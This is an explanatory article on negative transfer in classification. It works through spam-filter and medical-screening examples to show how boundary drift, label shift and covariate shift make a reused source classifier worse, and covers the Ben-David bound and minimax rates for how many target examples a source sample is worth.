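# Negative transfer in classification: how reusing a source-domain classifier can make target-domain risk worse

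## What negative transfer means and how it is measured

Transfer learning uses data or a trained model from one setting, where labelled examples are plentiful, to improve predictions in another, where they are scarce. The two settings usually differ somewhat, but they may have enough in common for the transferred data or model to help. Negative transfer occurs when predictions in the new setting are worse than those the same learning method would have made without the transferred data or model. Machine-learning researchers have studied the problem for two decades, and *Formal Bayesian Transfer Learning via the Total Risk Prior* (2025) still describes mitigating it as one of the field's major open problems.

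### Source, target and risk in a spam filter

Suppose an email provider has trained a filter on a large collection of messages that its existing users marked as spam or wanted. A new user signs up and marks a few dozen messages. The provider can give the new user the existing filter unchanged, train a new one on only those few dozen messages, or train one on both sets.

A message has features x (its words, sender and hour of arrival) and a label y, which is 1 for spam and 0 for wanted mail. The existing users' mail is the source domain, P, and the new user's mail, on which the filter has to work, is the target domain, Q. Each domain is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), so it determines both how often each kind of message arrives and how often the recipient regards such a message as spam. The provider has n_P labelled messages from the source and n_Q from the target, with n_P much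 larger. Bickel and Scheffer (2006), in *Dirichlet-Enhanced Spam Filtering based on Biased Samples*, started from this situation, in which every user's mail follows its own unknown distribution and publicly available labelled messages do not represent most inboxes well.

The regression function, η, gives the probability that a message with features x is spam, and is written η_P(x) for the source domain and η_Q(x) for the target. Its values can fall between 0 and 1 because people disagree about the same message. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (Yih, McCann and Kołcz, 2007) cites an estimate that two-thirds of email users want unsolicited commercial mail from firms they have already dealt with, while one-third consider it spam. If the provider's existing users split this way, η_P(x) is 1/3 for such a message, but η_Q(x) is close to 1 for a new user who considers it spam.

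The Bayes classifier predicts the more probable label at every x, which is spam where η(x) is above 1/2 and wanted mail elsewhere. No rule makes fewer mistakes on average. The source Bayes classifier delivers the commercial message above, while the target Bayes classifier blocks it. More source data would not settle this disagreement in the new user's favour, because extra messages from the existing users only make the estimate of 1/3 more precise. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of points where its predicted label changes. For a Bayes classifier, it generally lies where η crosses 1/2.

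The target risk of a classifier f is the probability that it mislabels a new message from the target:

R_Q(f) = Q(Y ≠ f(X)).

Even the Bayes classifier usually has some risk. Chang, Yih and McCann, in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, found that an optimal filter still performs poorly on disputed messages unless it considers user preferences. If one filter serves everybody, delivering the commercial message is wrong for one recipient in three, and blocking it is wrong for two in three. Excess risk is a classifier's risk minus the risk of the Bayes classifier for the same domain, which is the part a better rule could remove. If the best possible filter for the new user errs on 4% of messages and the provider's filter errs on 7%, the excess risk is 3 percentage points. In practice the Bayes risk is unknown, so experimenters estimate risk from labelled test messages, while theorists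 work with excess risk. The difference between two classifiers on the same target is the same on either scale, because the Bayes risk cancels.

### A performance drop is a different thing

A filter that errs on 3% of the existing users' mail and 9% of the new user's mail has suffered a performance drop, but it may still be the best filter available. The transfer is negative if that 9% is higher than the target-only baseline, which is the error the same learning method reaches on the new user's mail when it has only the new user's labels. In the invented error rates below, the performance drop is the second column minus the first, and the negative transfer gap is the second column minus the third, both in percentage points.

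| New user | Source filter on source mail | Source filter on the user's mail | Target-only filter on the user's mail | Performance drop | Negative transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3% | 9% | 15% | +6 | −6 |
| Ben | 8% | 6% | 4% | −2 | +2 |
| Carla | 3% | 14% | 10% | +11 | +4 |

Ana has labeled so few messages that a filter trained on them alone misclassifies 15% of her mail. The provider's filter has three times the error rate on her mail that it has for existing users, but that is still less than 15%, so she should use it. Ben gets mostly mail from colleagues, which is easy to tell from spam. The provider's filter makes fewer errors on his inbox than on the mail it was trained on, but a filter trained on his own labels makes even fewer, so the transfer is negative for him. A provider that checked only whether accuracy dropped for a new user would withdraw the filter from Ana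 and keep it for Ben.

### From an observation to a definition

Psychologists wrote about negative transfer in human learners before computer scientists did. The 2023 journal version of *A Survey on Negative Transfer* cites a 1989 study of it in six-year-olds solving problems by analogy. In the survey's preprint, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) date the first machine learning study to 2005. That year, Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues (2005) tried to predict whether a person would accept a meeting invitation in a short workshop paper, *To Transfer or Not To Transfer*.

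Twenty-one people took part, eight from a military exercise and thirteen from universities, and each supplied between 99 and 400 labelled invitations. Fifteen features described the inviter, the proposed meeting and any clashes in the calendar. The experimenters took one person as the target and one or more of the others as the source. They trained on 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the target person's examples and tested on another 100. Their method, hierarchical naive Bayes, fits separate simple probability models to the source and the target but pulls the corresponding parameters towards each other, and it estimates from the data how strongly to do so.

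The hierarchical method almost always did at least as well as a single model fitted to everyone's data merged together. For many pairs of dissimilar people, however, it did significantly worse than a model fitted to the target person's data alone. Only the comparison with the target-only model shows whether the borrowed data helped.

For over a decade the term had no more exact meaning than this. A widely read survey of transfer learning by Pan and Yang in 2010 mentioned negative transfer briefly, as the worst case of transfer between unrelated domains. The formal definition now in common use comes from Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, which later papers usually cite by its 2019 conference date. Let A be a learning algorithm, S the source data and T the target data, and write A(S, T) for the classifier that the algorithm returns. The symbol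 ∅ stands for an empty dataset. Negative transfer occurs when

R_Q(A(S, T)) > R_Q(A(∅, T)),

and the negative transfer gap is the left side minus the right side. A positive gap means harm. The survey by Zhang and colleagues adopted this definition, and *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026) still builds its proofs on it.

Reusing a source classifier unchanged does not use T, so it has no obvious target-only version, and the scheme needs one convention to cover it. The natural choice is the version in the table above, which trains the same type of model, with the same features and fitting procedure, on the n_Q target labels.

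### Why the algorithm has to stay fixed

The same A appears on both sides of the inequality, and Wang and colleagues give an argument for that choice by ruling out the alternatives. One might want a definition that does not depend on any algorithm, and say that a source is harmful when the best possible method with access to it does worse than the best possible method without it:

min over A of R_Q(A(S, T)) > min over A′ of R_Q(A′(∅, T)).

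The lowest target risk achievable with access to the source data is never higher than the lowest achievable without it. The best method that doesn't use the source data could be given that data and ignore it, and its risk would stay the same. Harm therefore arises only when a particular method relies on the source data.

A second candidate test compares one specific algorithm, given source data, with the best target-only method. Nobody can compute the best target-only error, even with unlimited test data, because it is a minimum over every conceivable method. The test also counts the algorithm's own faults as harm from the source. Suppose a crude method ignores the source data and so errs on 12% of the new user's mail with or without it, while the best target-only method errs on 7%. The test would report negative transfer of 5 points, although no transfer took place. Comparing the same algorithm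 with and without source data gives the correct gap of zero.

The gap measures the effect of the source data on one method, so a method that performs poorly on target data alone can have a clearly negative gap and still be a bad choice. Suppose a method misclassifies 12% of messages without the source and 9% with it. The source reduced its error by 3 percentage points, but if another method reaches 7% error using the target labels alone, the user should drop the source. Someone choosing a classifier to deploy therefore needs to consider the gap and the error of the best available target-only classifier separately.

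Some methods need adjustment before they can run without a source. A domain-adversarial network, for instance, learns features that a second network cannot use to distinguish source examples from target examples, so it needs two datasets. For its baseline, Wang and colleagues replaced the source data with the labelled target data and supplied the unlabelled target data as usual, keeping the architecture and training procedure the same.

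### The gap depends on the number of target labels

The baseline is trained on target labels, so it improves as they accumulate, and the gap changes even if the source does not. Suppose the provider's filter errs on 9% of a new user's mail. A filter fitted to ten of the user's own labels might err on 25%, one fitted to a hundred on 12%, and one fitted to a thousand on 5%. The gap then goes from −16 points to −3 to +4. A claim that a source is harmful or helpful is therefore incomplete without n_Q, the number of target labels.

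Wang and colleagues point out that with no target labels, the baseline is close to guesswork, and almost any source beats it. In their image experiments, one heavily corrupted source had a gap of −28.3 points with no target labels and +10.4 points when half of the target training images had labels. But they add that with enough target labels, a method can identify the regularities the two domains share and discard the rest, so a well-designed method may suffer less harm as n_Q grows.

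In Rosenstein and colleagues' meeting data, the share of pairs with significant harm fell as the target person supplied more examples, and so did the share with significant benefit. This finding probably differs from the adversarial network's mainly because the two methods use additional labels differently. The hierarchical model can rely less on the link between the two people as evidence of their differences accumulates. The adversarial network keeps matching the two sets of features however many labels it has, while its baseline improves. The studies also covered different ranges of target examples, with at most 32 in the meeting task, and used different measures. The meeting study counted significant pairs, while the adversarial network study reported points of accuracy.

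### Estimating the gap

The definition uses true risks, which an experimenter can only estimate. A usable estimate needs labelled target examples that neither classifier has trained on. Zhang and colleagues warn that the difference in risk cannot always be computed, because the baseline's error cannot be measured without target labels. A benchmark designer can solve this by hiding the target labels from the learning method and using them only for testing, but a provider has no labels to test with when a new user has not marked any examples.

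A classifier's risk also varies with its training sample, so a single positive gap may be due to chance. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026), which studies learning a decision policy from recorded data rather than classification, is a recent example of thorough reporting. It pairs every run that uses source data with a run on the target data alone, and counts a run as materially harmed if its policy's value is more than 0.010 below that of its target-only partner. Using every source indiscriminately harmed 18, 20, 21, 17 and 8 of 30 runs at the five sample sizes, compared with 3, 8, 8, 2 and 0 for a more selective method. At a sample size of 170, none of the selective runs were materially harmed, but 16.7% still fell below the baseline by a smaller amount. Reporting only an average, or only the runs that crossed the threshold, would have hidden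 part of this result.

Papers differ on whether a positive or negative value indicates harm. In *When to Transfer*, Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin (2025) use a "transfer gain", the target-only error minus the error with source data, which is negative when transfer does harm. They also describe Wang and colleagues' gap as negative under harm, which reverses the original sign convention. For classification, they replace the count of errors with a smooth approximation that is easier to analyse, so their gain is not exactly a difference in error rates.

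Two transfer methods are easier to compare when they share a baseline. Subtracting one method's gap from the other's then cancels the baseline and leaves the difference between their target risks. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* uses this step in its proof. If each method has its own baseline, the baselines don't cancel, and the method with the smaller gap may have the higher target risk.

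### How the source and the target can differ

Researchers sort differences between domains by which part of the joint distribution of features and labels stays fixed. That distribution is the product of the distribution of the features x and the probability of the label given x, η(x). It is also the product of the share of each label and the distribution of features within each label.

Under covariate shift, η_P and η_Q are equal and only the distribution of the features changes. The new user receives more invoices and fewer newsletters than the existing users but judges every message as they would. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, give the medical example of a classifier built from clinical studies and applied to the general public. The two Bayes classifiers agree wherever both domains have data, so harm comes from limits on learning, such as a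 model too simple to fit well everywhere or too few source examples of the messages the new user mostly gets.

Label shift leaves the features within each class alone and changes how common the classes are. Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020), in *Minimax optimal approaches to the label shift problem*, use an epidemic as their example: more people are ill than usual, but the illness produces the same symptoms. Let π_P and π_Q be the shares of label 1 in the two domains, and let g₁ and g₀ be the densities of the features within labels 1 and 0. Then

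η_P(x) = π_P g₁(x) / [π_P g₁(x) + (1 − π_P) g₀(x)],

and the formula for η_Q is the same with π_Q in place of π_P. So label shift changes η too. Say half of the source mail is spam but only a fifth of the new user's is. The odds of spam for any given message then fall to a quarter of what they were. A message with η_P(x) = 0.7 has odds of 7 to 3 in the source; in the target they are about 0.58 to 1, which makes η_Q(x) about 0.37. The source Bayes classifier blocks that message and the target one delivers it. The target boundary runs through the messages for which η_P(x) is 0.8.

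Posterior drift is a difference between η_P and η_Q. Cai and Wei define it for domains with the same feature distribution. Their examples include crowd workers and experts who label the same images with different accuracy, data corrupted in storage, and a disease whose incidence in some group changes after a new treatment. A broader definition counts any difference between η_P and η_Q, even if the feature distributions also differ, which makes label shift a special case. The broader definition suits the spam example, because a new user can both receive a different mix of mail and disagree with other people about whether some of it is spam.

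The term "label shift" does not have a settled meaning. Fan, Gao and Klusowski (2023), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Unreliable Source Data*, use it as another name for posterior drift, where the source and target have similar features but different η, and treat the epidemic type of problem as a special case. Readers therefore have to check whether a paper holds fixed the distribution of features within each label or the overall distribution of features.

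Posterior drift changes the better guess only when η crosses 1/2. If η falls from 0.9 in the source to 0.6 in the target, spam remains the better guess for that message, and the source labels still favor the correct answer. If η rises from 1/3 to 0.95, the better guess switches to spam. Boundary drift is posterior drift that makes the source and target Bayes classifiers disagree somewhere. Cai and Wei rule it out by assuming that η_P(x) and η_Q(x) never fall on opposite sides of 1/2. They defend this assumption for crowdsourcing, where workers can reasonably be expected to do no worse than random guessing and so, on balance, to agree with the experts. The assumption fails for the new user who hates commercial mail, because that user's labels reflect a different opinion rather than a cleaner version of the majority's labels. Fan and colleagues drop the assumption and let the two Bayes classifiers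 differ arbitrarily.

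## How a shifted decision boundary makes a reused classifier worse

The simplest way to reuse a source classifier is to leave it unchanged, as the email provider does when it gives the new user the existing filter. The filter's excess risk on the new user's mail depends on where it disagrees with the target Bayes classifier and how much each disagreement adds to the risk.

### The cost of a wrong guess

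A message with features x is spam with probability η_Q(x), so predicting spam is wrong with probability 1 − η_Q(x), and predicting wanted mail is wrong with probability η_Q(x). Making the less probable guess therefore raises the probability of error by |2η_Q(x) − 1|. In *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, Chen and Feng (2026) compare two values of η_Q(x). At 0.9, the less probable guess raises the probability of error from 0.1 to 0.9, an increase of 0.8. At 0.6, it raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.6, an increase of 0.2.

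Write f*_Q for the target Bayes classifier. A filter f pays this cost wherever it disagrees with f*_Q and pays nothing elsewhere. Averaging over the new user's mail gives the excess-risk identity:

R_Q(f) − R_Q(f*_Q) = E_Q[ |2η_Q(X) − 1| · 1{f(X) ≠ f*_Q(X)} ].

Here E_Q is the average over target messages, and the indicator 1{…} equals 1 where the two classifiers give different labels and 0 otherwise. The source regression function η_P does not appear in the formula, so source data affect the target risk only by changing which messages f and f*_Q label differently.

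Now let n_P grow without limit. Suppose that the learning method is flexible enough to find the source Bayes classifier, f*_P, and that the source data cover every kind of message the new user receives. The filter then approaches f*_P, and its excess risk on the target approaches

E_Q[ |2η_Q(X) − 1| · 1{f*_P(X) ≠ f*_Q(X)} ].

This limit is the error floor. It does not depend on n_P, so collecting more source data cannot lower it. The floor is zero if the two Bayes classifiers agree on all the new user's mail. Under boundary drift, it is positive unless the classifiers disagree only on messages that the user never receives or that are equally likely to belong to either class.

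### A boundary in the wrong place

Suppose x is a score from 0 to 1 for how promotional a message sounds, and the new user's messages are spread uniformly over that range. For this user, η_Q(x) is 0.1 when x is below 0.5 and 0.9 when x is above 0.5. The best filter blocks everything above 0.5 and still errs on 10% of messages, because the less common label has probability 0.1 at every x. The existing users receive the same mix of mail but are more tolerant, so η_P jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at x = 0.6 instead. With enough of their labels, the provider's filter blocks everything above 0.6.

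The two rules disagree on messages scoring between 0.5 and 0.6, which make up 10% of the mail. On these messages, the provider's filter has an error probability 0.8 higher than the best filter's, so its excess risk is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and its target risk is 0.18, against 0.10 for the best filter. On the existing users' mail, the provider's filter errs on 10% of messages, the lowest rate any filter can achieve there, so testing it on more source data would not reveal the problem.

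A smaller source sample would not help on average either. The estimated cut-off would scatter around 0.6, and an estimate of 0.57 would give the new user a lower risk than one of 0.63. But if the estimates average 0.6, their mean distance from 0.5 is at least 0.1, so the expected excess risk is at least 0.08 at every sample size.

A target-only filter learns its cut-off t from the new user's labels, and its excess risk is 0.8 × |t − 0.5|. Its expected risk is therefore 0.10 + 0.8m, where m is the mean location error, the average distance between t and 0.5. This is lower than the risk of the provider's filter when m is below 0.1. The negative transfer gap is 0.08 − 0.8m, which is −0.08 when m is 0.2 and +0.04 when m is 0.05. The number of labels needed to reach a given m depends on how quickly the method learns.

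The floor also depends on how sharply η_Q changes near the boundary. Suppose η_Q(x) = x, so that the probability of spam rises steadily and still crosses 1/2 at 0.5. A source boundary at 0.6 again produces disagreement on 10% of messages, but these messages now have spam probabilities between 0.5 and 0.6. Choosing the wrong label increases the probability of error by 0 at 0.5 and by 0.2 at 0.6. The average increase is 0.1, so the floor is 0.01 instead of 0.08. Doubling the shift would double the floor in the original example but quadruple it here, because both the share of messages with disagreement and the average increase in error probability would double.

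With several features, the boundary is a curve or surface that can rotate as well as move. *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (Wang and Ning, 2025) describes drift as a translation or rotation of the region where the Bayes classifier predicts 1, plus some remaining mismatch. Fan and colleagues analyse rotation for logistic regression, whose boundary is flat. When the source and target coefficients differ in direction by up to an angle Δ, their bound on the risk from source data contains a term proportional to Δ² that does not shrink as n_P grows. The angle is squared for the same reason as in the gradual example, because a larger angle increases both the number of disagreements and the risk each one typically adds.

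### Source labels that are only weaker

The new user's η_Q again jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at 0.5, but now the existing users' boundary is also at 0.5. The existing users' labels differ only in being less consistent, with η_P equal to 0.4 below the boundary and 0.6 above it. Random labelling mistakes could produce this pattern. If each label has the same chance of flipping, η_P is a linear function of η_Q, and a 37.5% chance turns 0.9 into 0.6 and 0.1 into 0.4.

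The average difference between η_P and η_Q is now 0.3, compared with 0.08 when the boundary moved to 0.6, so by this measure the posterior drift is much larger. Yet the source Bayes classifier still blocks everything above 0.5, as the target one does, so the error floor is zero. Weak labels make the boundary harder to locate from a limited source sample, but this difficulty disappears as the sample grows.

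Before that limit, the same misplaced cut-off adds four times as much excess risk on the target as on the source, because a wrong guess counts for 0.8 there instead of 0.2. A filter with an excess risk of 0.5 percentage points on the existing users' mail has an excess risk of 2 points on the new user's mail. Both shrink to zero together. Fan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the region where the source labels lean strongly enough in the same direction as the target labels. The target error in that region shrinks with the source classifier's excess risk on the source, provided the source data also do not cover any part of the target too thinly.

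Uneven labelling mistakes can be much more harmful. Suppose the existing users have the same preferences as the new user and never mark wanted mail as spam, but mark only half of the spam they receive. Then η_P(x) is half of η_Q(x) and never exceeds 0.45, so the source Bayes classifier has no decision boundary and delivers everything. Since half of the new user's mail is spam, the classifier's target risk is 0.50.

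### A change in how common one class is

Label shift also moves the boundary, and the resulting error can be large. Suppose a clinic develops a test whose scores are normally distributed with variance 1, with a mean of 1 among ill people and −1 among healthy people. Half of the people in the development sample are ill, but the clinic then uses the test to screen a population in which only 10% are ill.

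At a score of x, the density among the ill is e^(2x) times the density among the healthy. If π is the share of people who are ill, the odds of illness at that score are

e^(2x) · π / (1 − π).

The Bayes classifier predicts illness where these odds exceed 1, so its threshold is

x = ½ ln[(1 − π)/π].

With π = 0.5 the threshold is 0. With π = 0.1 it is ½ ln 9, or about 1.10.

The source rule, with its threshold at 0, misclassifies 15.9% of ill people and 15.9% of healthy people, so its overall error stays at 15.9% when it moves from the clinic to screening. But the best threshold for screening has an error of 7.0%, and calling everybody healthy has an error of 10%. A target-only method trained on a few screened people, nearly all of them healthy, might ignore the score, call everybody healthy, and still beat the source rule.

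The excess-risk identity accounts for the difference between the source rule's error rate of 15.9% and the best rule's 7.0%. About 16.5% of the screened population score between 0 and 1.10, where the source rule predicts illness and the best rule predicts health. Healthy people in this range make up 12.7% of the population, and ill people make up 3.8%. The source rule misclassifies the healthy people and the best rule misclassifies the ill people, so the source rule's error rate is 12.7 − 3.8 = 8.9 percentage points higher.

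The best rule achieves its low error by missing 54% of the ill people. Target risk weights a missed illness and a false alarm equally, so a clinic that considered missed illnesses worse would choose a lower threshold. In this example, the two populations differ only in the share of ill people, so knowing the new share would be enough to correct the threshold.

### Harm when the domains agree on every label

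Covariate shift does not move the boundary, but a source classifier can still do harm if its model class, the set of rules the learning method can choose from, is too simple to contain the Bayes classifier. Every available rule then makes some errors, and the method picks one whose errors fall where source examples are rare.

Suppose x ranges from 0 to 1, and the correct label in both domains is 1 when x is between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0 otherwise. In the source, 90% of examples lie below 0.5 and 10% above it, spread evenly within each half. In the target, the proportions are reversed. The learning method can use only one cut-off, predicting 1 on one side and 0 on the other.

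On the source, the best rule with a single cut-off predicts 1 above 0.3. It is wrong only above 0.7, where 6% of source examples and 54% of target examples lie. Even with unlimited source data, the method would therefore have a 54% error on the target, which is worse than a coin toss. With enough target data, it would learn the best single cut-off for the target, predicting 1 below 0.7, which has a 6% error. If the method could use two cut-offs, it would learn the correct interval, 0.3 to 0.7, from source data alone and make no errors in either domain.

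Statisticians have long known that the same effect occurs in regression. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces the analysis to Shimodaira's work in 2000 and gives the example of fitting a linear model to a quadratic relationship. The straight line that best fits a curve depends on which part of the curve the data come from. This problem disappears when the model class contains the true relationship. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of such cases, fitting the source data by ordinary maximum likelihood achieves the best error rate that any algorithm can guarantee.

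When the model is too simple, the usual correction is to give more weight to source examples of kinds that are common in the target. But a few very large weights can make the fitted model much more variable, as Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) point out in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*.

### The Ben-David bound

The best-known theoretical guarantee for a reused classifier comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let H be the model class. For every classifier h in H,

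R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

The source risk, R_P(h), is the probability that h mislabels a source example, which anyone with labelled source data can estimate.

The divergence d(P, Q), called the HΔH-divergence, measures how differently the source and target features are distributed, as far as classifiers in H can detect. Any two classifiers in H disagree with each other on some fraction of source examples and some fraction of target examples. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs. Checking whether two classifiers disagree requires no labels, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate it. The published theorem uses such an estimate and adds a term for sampling error.

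The joint error, λ, is the smallest total error that any one classifier in H can achieve on the two domains:

λ = min over h in H of [R_P(h) + R_Q(h)].

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves this minimum. If h is wrong about a target example, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(h*) plus the frequency of disagreement on the target. That frequency exceeds the frequency of disagreement on the source by at most ½ d(P, Q). On the source, h and h* disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the frequency of disagreement there is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

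The table applies it to the examples above. In each case H contains the rules with a single cut-off, and h is the rule that unlimited source data would produce.

| Example | Source risk | ½ d(P, Q) | λ | Bound | Actual target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both boundaries at 0.5, equally consistent labels | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Source boundary at 0.6 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
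| Both boundaries at 0.5, weaker source labels | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Share of ill people falls from 50% to 10% | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Covariate shift with a single cut-off | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.46 | 0.54 |

Moving the source boundary from 0.5 to 0.6 leaves the source risk and the divergence unchanged. Only λ increases, from 0.20 to 0.28. This increase of 0.08 equals the reused filter's excess risk. The features are uniform in both domains before and after the move, so no one could detect the move by comparing feature distributions.

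*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case. The features in both domains are uniform between 0 and 1, but the source label is 1 above 1/2 and the target label is 1 below it. At every x, any classifier is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its source and target errors add up to 1 even though the divergence is zero. Estimating λ requires labelled data from both domains, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it the "inestimable adaptability term".

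Ben-David and colleagues expected labelling differences to be small in practice and concentrated on estimating the divergence. They too used the example of a spam filter for a new user, and assumed that "users generally agree on what is spam and what is not". Like Cai and Wei's assumption, this one fails for the new user who hates commercial mail.

Besides boundary drift, the joint error λ includes the unavoidable error from inconsistent labels in both domains, which accounts for all of the 0.20 in the first row of the table. In the last row, λ is 0.60 even though the domains agree on every label, because no single cut-off suits both. Ben-David and colleagues argue that when λ is large, one cannot hope to find a good target classifier by training only on the source. This is reasonable when labels are nearly certain, but it fails for the weakened labels, where λ is 0.50 and training on the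 source still produces the best possible target classifier.

Another version of the bound replaces λ with the average difference between η_P and η_Q. Ben-David and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues give slightly different forms of it. The new term excludes error caused by an overly simple model class, and it is zero under covariate shift. But it is 0.08 when the boundary moves to 0.6 and 0.30 when the labels merely weaken, so the penalty is larger for the harmless change.

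The divergence can also be large when transfer does no harm. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2* of a short course on transfer learning, consider a target spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and a source spread uniformly between 0 and 2, with the correct cut-off at 1/2 in both. Half of the source examples fall outside the target's range, which makes ½ d(P, Q) equal to 1/2. The cut-off can still be learned from the other half, so the target error goes to zero as the source sample grows.

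The survey of negative transfer by Zhang and colleagues uses the Ben-David bound to list possible causes of harm, including poor source data and a large divergence between the domains. The list is useful, but a high bound does not show that harm has occurred, because the bound is only an upper limit on the target risk and does not include the error of the target-only baseline. In the table, the actual risk is always well below the bound.

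## How many target examples a source sample is worth

Suppose the email provider has 10,000 labelled messages from existing users and wants to know how many labelled messages from the new user would be equally useful. The provider can estimate this number from minimax rates, which include a lower limit on the error of any method. The Ben-David bound is not enough, because it gives only an upper limit on a classifier's error and does not include the number of target labels.

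### What a minimax rate measures

A minimax rate describes the best guarantee that any learning method can offer for a whole class of problems. The theorist first fixes the class, such as all pairs of source and target whose Bayes classifiers agree. Each method has some pair on which it does worst, meaning that its excess risk on the target, averaged over random training samples, is highest there. The minimax risk is the lowest worst-case value that any method achieves:

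min over methods f̂ of max over pairs (P, Q) of E[R_Q(f̂) − R_Q(f*_Q)].

The rate is how fast this quantity shrinks as the samples grow. Establishing it requires a method that achieves the rate and a proof that no method can beat it. That proof usually involves constructing several problems that need different classifiers but produce nearly indistinguishable data. Constant factors usually remain unknown, so the rate alone can't predict the error at a given sample size.

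With target data alone, the rate in Cai and Wei's setting is

n_Q^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

Here d is the number of features. The smoothness β, which is at most 1, limits how quickly η_Q changes, so that its values at two points a distance r apart differ by at most a constant times r^β. The margin parameter α describes how rare doubtful messages are, in that the share of the new user's mail with η_Q within t of 1/2 is at most a constant times t^α. With β = 1, d = 2 and α = 1, the exponent is −1/2, so four times as many labels halve the excess risk.

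If a source sample lowers the excess risk as much as N extra target labels would, N is its effective sample size.

### When the domains share a boundary

Cai and Wei assume that the two Bayes classifiers agree everywhere. Source labels can then be weak but never misleading, and their value depends on how far η_P is from 1/2 at points where η_Q is close to it. The relative signal exponent, γ, describes this relation:

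|η_P(x) − ½| ≥ C_γ |η_Q(x) − ½|^γ at every x.

A message with η_Q(x) = 0.6 is 0.1 away from 1/2. If C_γ = 1 and γ = 1, η_P(x) is also at least 0.6. If γ = 2 instead, the condition guarantees a distance of only 0.1² = 0.01, so η_P(x) may be as low as 0.51.

The minimax rate with both samples is

(n_P^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d)) + n_Q)^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

This is the target-only rate for a larger sample, in which the n_P source examples count as n_P^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d)) target examples. With β = 1 and d = 2, 10,000 source messages count as 10,000 target messages when γ = 1 and as about 464 when γ = 2, up to constants.

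A rough calculation shows why γ changes the exponent of n_P and not just a constant factor. Suppose η_Q(x) is a distance t from 1/2. A method can average the labels of nearby messages only within a radius where η_Q stays on the same side of 1/2. With β = 1 and d = 2, that radius is proportional to t, so the neighbourhood contains about n_P t² source messages. The number of labels needed to distinguish a probability from 1/2 is about one over its squared distance from 1/2, which means 1/t² target labels or, when γ = 2, 1/t⁴ source labels. There are therefore enough source labels to classify messages for which n_P t² is at least 1/t⁴.

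For 10,000 source messages, the smallest such t is about 0.215. At that distance one target label is worth 1/t², or about 21.5, source labels, so the effective sample size is 10,000/21.5, or about 464. With a million source messages, t falls to 0.1, one target label is worth 100 source labels, and the effective sample size is 10,000. A hundredfold increase in source data raises the effective sample size only about 22-fold, because the source labels are least informative on the messages still in doubt.

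The source sample helps substantially only when its effective sample size is much larger than n_Q. With γ = 2 in the same example, a user who has already labelled 1,000 messages would need far more than 32,000 source messages to benefit much.

A source label can also be worth more than a target label when γ is below 1. In Cai and Wei's simulations, γ is 0.3. Where a target label is 1 with probability 0.55, a source label is 1 with probability 0.91, so a few source labels show which class is more likely, while doing the same with target labels would take hundreds.

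The rate omits constants that can be large. In the earlier example, where each source label has a 37.5% chance of being flipped, η_P is a quarter as far from 1/2 as η_Q everywhere, so γ = 1 and C_γ = 1/4. Near the boundary, a source label is worth about a sixteenth of a target label, so 10,000 source labels are worth about 625 target labels, although the formula gives 10,000.

The count also depends on what one assumes about η_P. Cai and Wei require only η_Q to be smooth. Liu, Li and Shang (2020) give η_P its own smoothness, β_P, in *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, and find that the rate improves once β_P exceeds γβ. For example, with two features, no target labels, γ = 1, α = 1 and a fairly rough η_Q (β = 0.5), the excess risk shrinks like n_P^(−1/3) if η_P isn't assumed to be smooth, and like n_P^(−1/2) if β_P = 1.

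### When the boundaries differ

None of these counts applies to the new user who hates commercial mail, because that user and the existing users have different boundaries. Fan and colleagues allow the source to point the wrong way and measure how much damage it can do near the target boundary. They define the source's signal strength at x as |η_P(x) − ½| if η_P and η_Q lie on the same side of 1/2, and as zero otherwise. The signal is weak where it falls below C_γ|η_Q(x) − ½|^γ. The ambiguity level, ε(z), is an upper limit on

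E_Q[ |η_Q(X) − ½| · 1{weak signal at X and |η_Q(X) − ½| ≤ z} ].

By the excess-risk identity, misclassifying all of these weak-signal messages would add at most 2ε(z) to the target risk. Messages with η_Q further than z from 1/2 are excluded because the target labels alone are enough to classify them.

In the gradual example, where η_Q(x) = x, suppose the source labels change decisively at 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the source is wrong only between 0.5 and 0.6. If the new user has so few labels that every message with η_Q between 0.2 and 0.8 is in doubt, guessing at random on these messages would add 0.09 to the risk, while following the source would add only 0.01. If more labels narrow the doubtful range to between 0.4 and 0.6, guessing adds 0.01, and so does following the source, which is wrong on half of the range. With one feature and β = 1, n_Q labels determine η_Q to within about n_Q^(−1/3),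 so narrowing the range this much would mean going from about 37 labels to about 1,000, up to constants.

The general rate has the same structure. If η_P is smooth enough, the minimax excess risk is, up to logarithmic factors, the smaller of

n_P^(−β(1+α)/(2γβ+d)) + ε(c·n_Q^(−β/(2β+d))) and n_Q^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)),

where c is a constant. The expression inside ε is the precision with which the target labels determine η_Q. When the ambiguity level is zero, the result agrees with Cai and Wei's.

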